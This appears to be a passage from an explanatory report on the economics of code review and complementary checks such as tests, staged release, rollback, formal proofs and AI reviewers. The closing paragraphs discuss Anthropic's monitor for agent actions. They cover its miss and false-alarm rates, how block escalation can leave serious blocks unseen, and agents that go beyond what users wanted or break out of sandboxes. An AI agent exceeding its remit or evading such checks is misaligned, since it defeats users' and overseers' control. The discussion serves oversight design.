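Paraspatki and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether Meta could get more careful review for its riskiest code changes. The trial covered more than 15,000 changes with risk scores in the top 5%, excluding configuration changes. In the treatment group, the system automatically assigned an additional reviewer, chosen for recent work on the same files and with the same author. If the author tried to merge the change without approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one, a warning appeared. The author could still merge after giving a brief reason, such as an urgent fix.

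Reviewers commented more, and authors revised more and rarely bypassed the warning. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk cut-off rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%.

That is good evidence that the assignment, which took relatively little effort, changed how people worked, but weaker evidence that they found more faults. A lower risk score means that the change looks less like past changes that caused incidents. An author could lower the score by fixing a bug, but also by moving half of the code into another change. To estimate d, Meta would need to compare how many incidents the two groups caused. If 1% of these changes cause an incident, 15,000 of them would produce about 150 incidents, enough to show a large improvement but not a small one.

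The choice of reviewer also mattered. Engineers complained that Meta's existing recommender, which favoured people likely to respond quickly, sometimes picked reviewers who didn't know the code. Paraspatki and colleagues built a new one that gave more weight to experience with the files and the quality of past reviews. In a second trial, on more than 5,000 high-risk changes, the recommended reviewers made 9.94% more comments and gave 7.77% more approvals. The increase in approvals could mean that better-informed reviewers were willing to decide, or that they checked less.

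### How far the threshold moves

When a $150 review caught half of all faults, the online shop's threshold for review was a 2% chance that a change was faulty. The threshold rises to 7.4% if the review catches 13.6% of faults, and to 20% if it catches only 5%. A change with a 10% chance of being faulty is therefore worth reviewing at the start of the reviewer's day but perhaps not at the end.

For four measured fault rates, the next table shows how much the average fault must cost before a $150 review pays for itself. The two lower detection rates come from quick decisions, not $150 reviews, so they show what happens if careful review is reduced to clicking "approve".

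| What counts as a fault | Rate | Reviewer catches 50% | Catches 13.6% | Catches 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change caused an incident (Meta, 2023) | 0.17% | $176,000 | $650,000 | $1.8 million |
| Change had a defect (one open-source project) | 8% | $3,750 | $14,000 | $37,500 |
| AI bug fix was unfit for production (Linux Foundation, lower figure) | 25% | $1,200 | $4,400 | $12,000 |
| AI change failed a blocking criterion (Fable 5.2, upper limit) | 50.9% | $590 | $2,200 | $5,900 |

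The highest amount is about 3,000 times the lowest. Most of that difference comes from the fault rate, which varies mainly with the definition of a fault. An incident at Meta costs far more on average than a change that a maintainer would send back. Detection accounts for a factor of ten and is the part that a company can most easily measure for itself.

A company can measure how often its reviewers notice faults by planting known faults in changes that the reviewers believe are real, then removing the faults before release. If reviewers catch 50 of 100 planted faults, their true catch rate for faults of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. Planting 100 faults takes some work, but without this test the company can't distinguish a good reviewer from one who approves everything.

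The formula sets a higher threshold when d is lower, so worse reviewers lead to more changes going live unread. That is reasonable for the shop, since reviews that miss most faults are a waste of money. For a trading firm that could lose $100 million, the threshold only rises from 3 in a million to 30 in a million, so nearly every change still needs review. But if a change has an expected loss of $1 million, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of faults still leaves an expected loss of $864,000. The review can be worth its cost without making the change safe enough to release, so the firm needs either better reviewers or another kind of check.

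### Which faults other checks catch

| Check | Works best on | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Wrong results in situations that somebody thought of | Situations that nobody thought of, such as a payment whose reply gets lost |
| Staged release | Faults that show up quickly in real use, such as CrowdStrike's crash | Faults that wait for a date or an unusual event, such as Knight Capital's |
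| Automatic rollback | Faults that set off an alarm and do little lasting harm | Silent errors, and harm that nobody can undo, such as an insulin overdose |
| Formal proof | Violations of a stated rule, however rare | Rules that are missing or wrong |
| Second AI reviewer | Recognisable mistakes and security flaws, in any amount of code | Faults that depend on facts outside the code, such as an outdated wiki |

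Tests are the easiest of these to repeat, so they should run on every change. They are weaker evidence for AI-written code because the agent often writes them too. When Snowflake built its benchmark, it required the tests for each task to fail on the old code and pass on the real fix. A team can do the same with an agent's tests. A new test that also passes on the old code doesn't show whether the change worked, although it may still catch later damage.

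Staged release relies on real use to expose faults, so it works better for large services. If a fault affects one request in a million, a service that sends 1% of its billion daily requests to the new version will encounter it about ten times on the first day. A bank that does the same with a million daily payments has only about a 1% chance of encountering it that day. Even at a large service, operators still have to notice the fault, which is easy if it causes a crash but hard if it makes a price slightly wrong.

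Automatic rollback reduces L without finding the fault. Meta accepts it as a partial substitute for a reviewer. An author can clear the high-risk flag on a change by adding a plan for undoing it safely, such as a switch that turns the new code off. Suppose the shop's $15,000 fault would do its damage evenly over ten days. If an alarm triggers a rollback after an hour, the loss is about $60, so a $150 review would cost more than it could save. This only works if the alarm measures something the fault affects. An alarm that detects only crashes would miss a rounding error in the shop's delivery charges.

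Formal methods are most useful for faults that depend on timing. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of Paxos, a procedure that lets several computers agree on a value. With three computers, the messages in a single round can arrive in more than 90,000 different orders, even if none are lost or repeated. A reviewer might consider five of these orders, and a test suite a few hundred. Amazon's cloud division combined language models with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to analyse what a program can do, and found over 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects.

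Many of these bugs were in code that handles errors and failures. Such code rarely runs, so tests and staged releases don't exercise it much, but a service depends on it when something else has already failed. Brooker says that even the most advanced models miss such bugs when they work alone. Amazon has an interest in that claim because it sells access to the method, but the number of possible orders makes the claim plausible. The method would do little for a web page that shows the wrong price, because the difficulty there is knowing what the price should be.

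A second AI reviewer has the widest range and may now be better than most people at finding security flaws. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in an Anthropic test based on 1,829 published ones. The model may have learned about some of these in training, and the figure doesn't show how many false alarms it raised. The result for new bugs is more useful for choosing a reviewer. A security firm reported that every other leading model it tested missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Two different models are therefore likely to catch more bugs than one model run twice.

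An AI reviewer's independence also depends on what it reads. Anthropic's automated check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. When Anthropic included these, the check did worse on real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A company that uses AI to review code could test the same idea by withholding the author's summary until the reviewer reaches a verdict.

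False alarms limit how much of this work a person can supervise. In Anthropic's tests, an early version of the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. At those rates, the check would block 83 of them, along with about 4,000 harmless actions. A person who reviewed every block would find a real problem in about one of 49, and would probably soon start approving them without checking.

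Anthropic avoids this by sending a blocked action back to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to do the job. The user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This event trigger keeps the user's workload small, but a single serious block may never reach anyone. An organisation might therefore want some categories of action, such as deleting production data, to go to a person the first time they are blocked.

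Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and says the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". Its own experiment suggests that a long series of permission requests is a poor way to get careful review. A single request to approve the whole plan, sent to someone who knows the system and can refuse, seems more likely to work.
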